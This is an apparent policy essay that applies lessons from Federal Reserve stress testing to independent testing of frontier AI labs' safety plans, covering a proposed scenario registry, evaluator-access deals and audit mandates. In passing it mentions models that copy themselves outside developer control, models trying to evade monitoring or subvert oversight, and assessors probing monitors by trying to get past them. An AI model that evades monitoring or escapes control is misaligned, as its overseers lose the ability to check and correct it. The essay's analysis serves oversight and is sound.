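Banks complained that the Fed calculated their capital requirements with models they couldn't examine, and that their results swung unpredictably from year to year. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to invite comments on the scenarios each year. The documentation would include equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change but regretted that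 the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) notes that the public would also be able to comment on any material change to the models.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's scenarios, which were much like the ones it had proposed in October. It kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the final scenarios had smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities than the draft. This shows that a regulator can soften a scenario between draft and test, though a small reduction after consultation doesn't prove that the banks captured the process. Publishing the scenarios at both stages at least lets outsiders see such changes.

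The Fed had itself argued against full disclosure in 2019. It feared that banks would change their businesses in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks, and that they would copy its models and so all miss the same dangers. Suppose its model predicts a loss of 10 percent on one type of loan and 4 percent on another, when both would actually lose 7 percent. A bank that knows this can swap the first type for the second and report a smaller loss, although it is no safer.

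Some evidence suggests that banks respond to the tests. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett et al., 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter from which a test started, but that the rise reversed in the next quarter. *Stress tests and small business lending* (Cortés et al., 2020) found that the most affected banks moved small-business lending away from riskier areas. Small banks outside the test took over much of that lending, so some of the risk moved to banks the Fed wasn't testing.

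Secrecy may not have prevented much of this. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could have guessed its 2014 result well from its 2013 result without knowing anything about the model.

Publishing a stress-test model also has a poor precedent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, set out its full stress test in a public rule. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's parameters and that its house-price scenario was too mild. Both companies were still passing the test in 2008, months before the government took control of them. The main fault was not updating the model, but a regulator that has to consult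 the public on every material change may find it harder to keep up. This would matter even more for AI, where a scenario can go out of date in a few months.

For safety plans, whether to publish depends on what companies would do with the information. If the example lab learns that the test includes an eight-month installation and builds the safeguard in advance, publication makes everyone safer. If it learns that the examiner counts a safeguard as installed once a filter is switched on, it may switch on a bad filter. This is a reason to publish the scenarios but vary how examiners check the response. Some details should stay secret anyway, because a list of conditions that defeat a company's safeguards would help an attacker.

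An examiner could also publish the range of conditions but keep its selection secret. If it drew four of the 100 cases each year, the lab could prepare only by improving its plan across the whole range.

| Plan | Chance of surviving four random cases |
|---|---|
| 30-point buffer | 3% |
| 30-point buffer with preparation | 9% |
| 45-point buffer with preparation | 57% |
| 60-point buffer | 74% |
| 60-point buffer with preparation | 100% |

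The result would depend partly on luck. The 60-point buffer survives 93 of the 100 cases but would still fail the test about one year in four. A lab that failed would complain, as the banks did, that its result depended on the draw. In April 2025, the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to reduce such swings. For an AI plan, it might be better to require the lab to fix any failure the draw reveals, with no other penalty.

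### A registry of scenarios

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and an independent technical panel with rotating members would decide which scenarios to include and how auditors assess the responses. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file in advance the action they would take in each scenario, the threshold for taking it and the resources set aside for it.

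Comparing these filings could reveal failures that no single company would find. Suppose a developer's plan for a stolen model relies on a cloud company shutting down the thief's computers within an hour, but the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable alone. Mengesha also wants scenarios that cross the usual categories, such as a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but can't improve itself. Current safety plans have no explicit triggers for these.

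The registry would mainly test what people do after prevention fails, but most of the example lab's scenarios are about whether a safeguard is ready in time. A panel could use the same library for both.

Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a written trigger limits their managers' freedom and the benefits go mostly to others. Good plans could therefore earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its trigger occurred, but someone would have to establish that the trigger had occurred. METR and Anthropic, in its August report, already disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the automated-research threshold.

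Mengesha admits that the proposal could fail in several ways. The library might be too narrow to include new dangers that cross categories, or too broad for anyone to prepare for properly. Companies might treat filing a plan as preparation, or file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. The panel could also be captured by companies that want fewer threats in the library or by officials who want more power.

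Unannounced drills would catch some of the plans filed for show. Capture of the panel is harder to prevent. Rotating its members stops one person from dominating, but helps less if the replacements all come from the same few companies and research groups. Mengesha recommends reviewing the registry's design regularly and starting small. A first version could begin in one country or sector, and would need only a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular tabletop exercises, which RAND already runs for government responses.

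### What outsiders may do today

Nobody has built such a registry, but outsiders have recently gained more access to frontier developers. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside them). The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms.

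| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Room to add scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can raise them in its reports, but not force Anthropic to test them |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice | Can design tests of those claims |
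| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Can use some of its own tests on models OpenAI provides |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Little, since the aim is monitoring and debugging |

OpenAI's arrangements mostly let outsiders devise tests of its models, not of its plan. The first phase focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research could find that a model tries to evade monitoring, but that finding would not show whether executives would stop using the model with a competitor two months behind. The closest to a test of the plan is a second METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, for which the two have a preliminary agreement. Monitoring is part of the plan, and an assessor can test it by trying to get past it.

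Anthropic's arrangement is broader. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR's staff have roughly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. The article says Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This improves on the terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed that review, although it removed nothing.

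Even narrow categories of redaction can cover a lot of important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge METR's reasoning for themselves.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce has six weeks, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;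 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. This is a serious gap for someone looking for scenarios, because staff often know which part of a plan would fail first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

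Independence is a problem even when evaluators have good access. Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. But METR still depends on the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this dependence affected how it designed the process and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and it publicly questioned Anthropic's account of the automated-research threshold. An evaluator in this position might still hesitate to demand a scenario that it expected the company to fail.

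Legal requirements could reduce that dependence. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors usually check whether a company did what it promised. If they do the same in Illinois, they could catch a lab that ignored its 30-point buffer, but not one that kept to it but needed 60 points. The state would have to give auditors explicit authority to add scenarios.

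The federal arrangement is voluntary but will start sooner. Under the White House accord on AI, six of the companies that signed it in September have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An internal team can write any scenario its managers allow, while the scenarios an outside auditor can write will depend on the contract.

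The standards could require each company to test its plan every year against at least one scenario that it did not choose. Since the companies will hire their own auditors, an auditor who picked a hard scenario might lose the next contract. A panel like Mengesha's could supply the scenario instead, and the auditor would check how the company responded.
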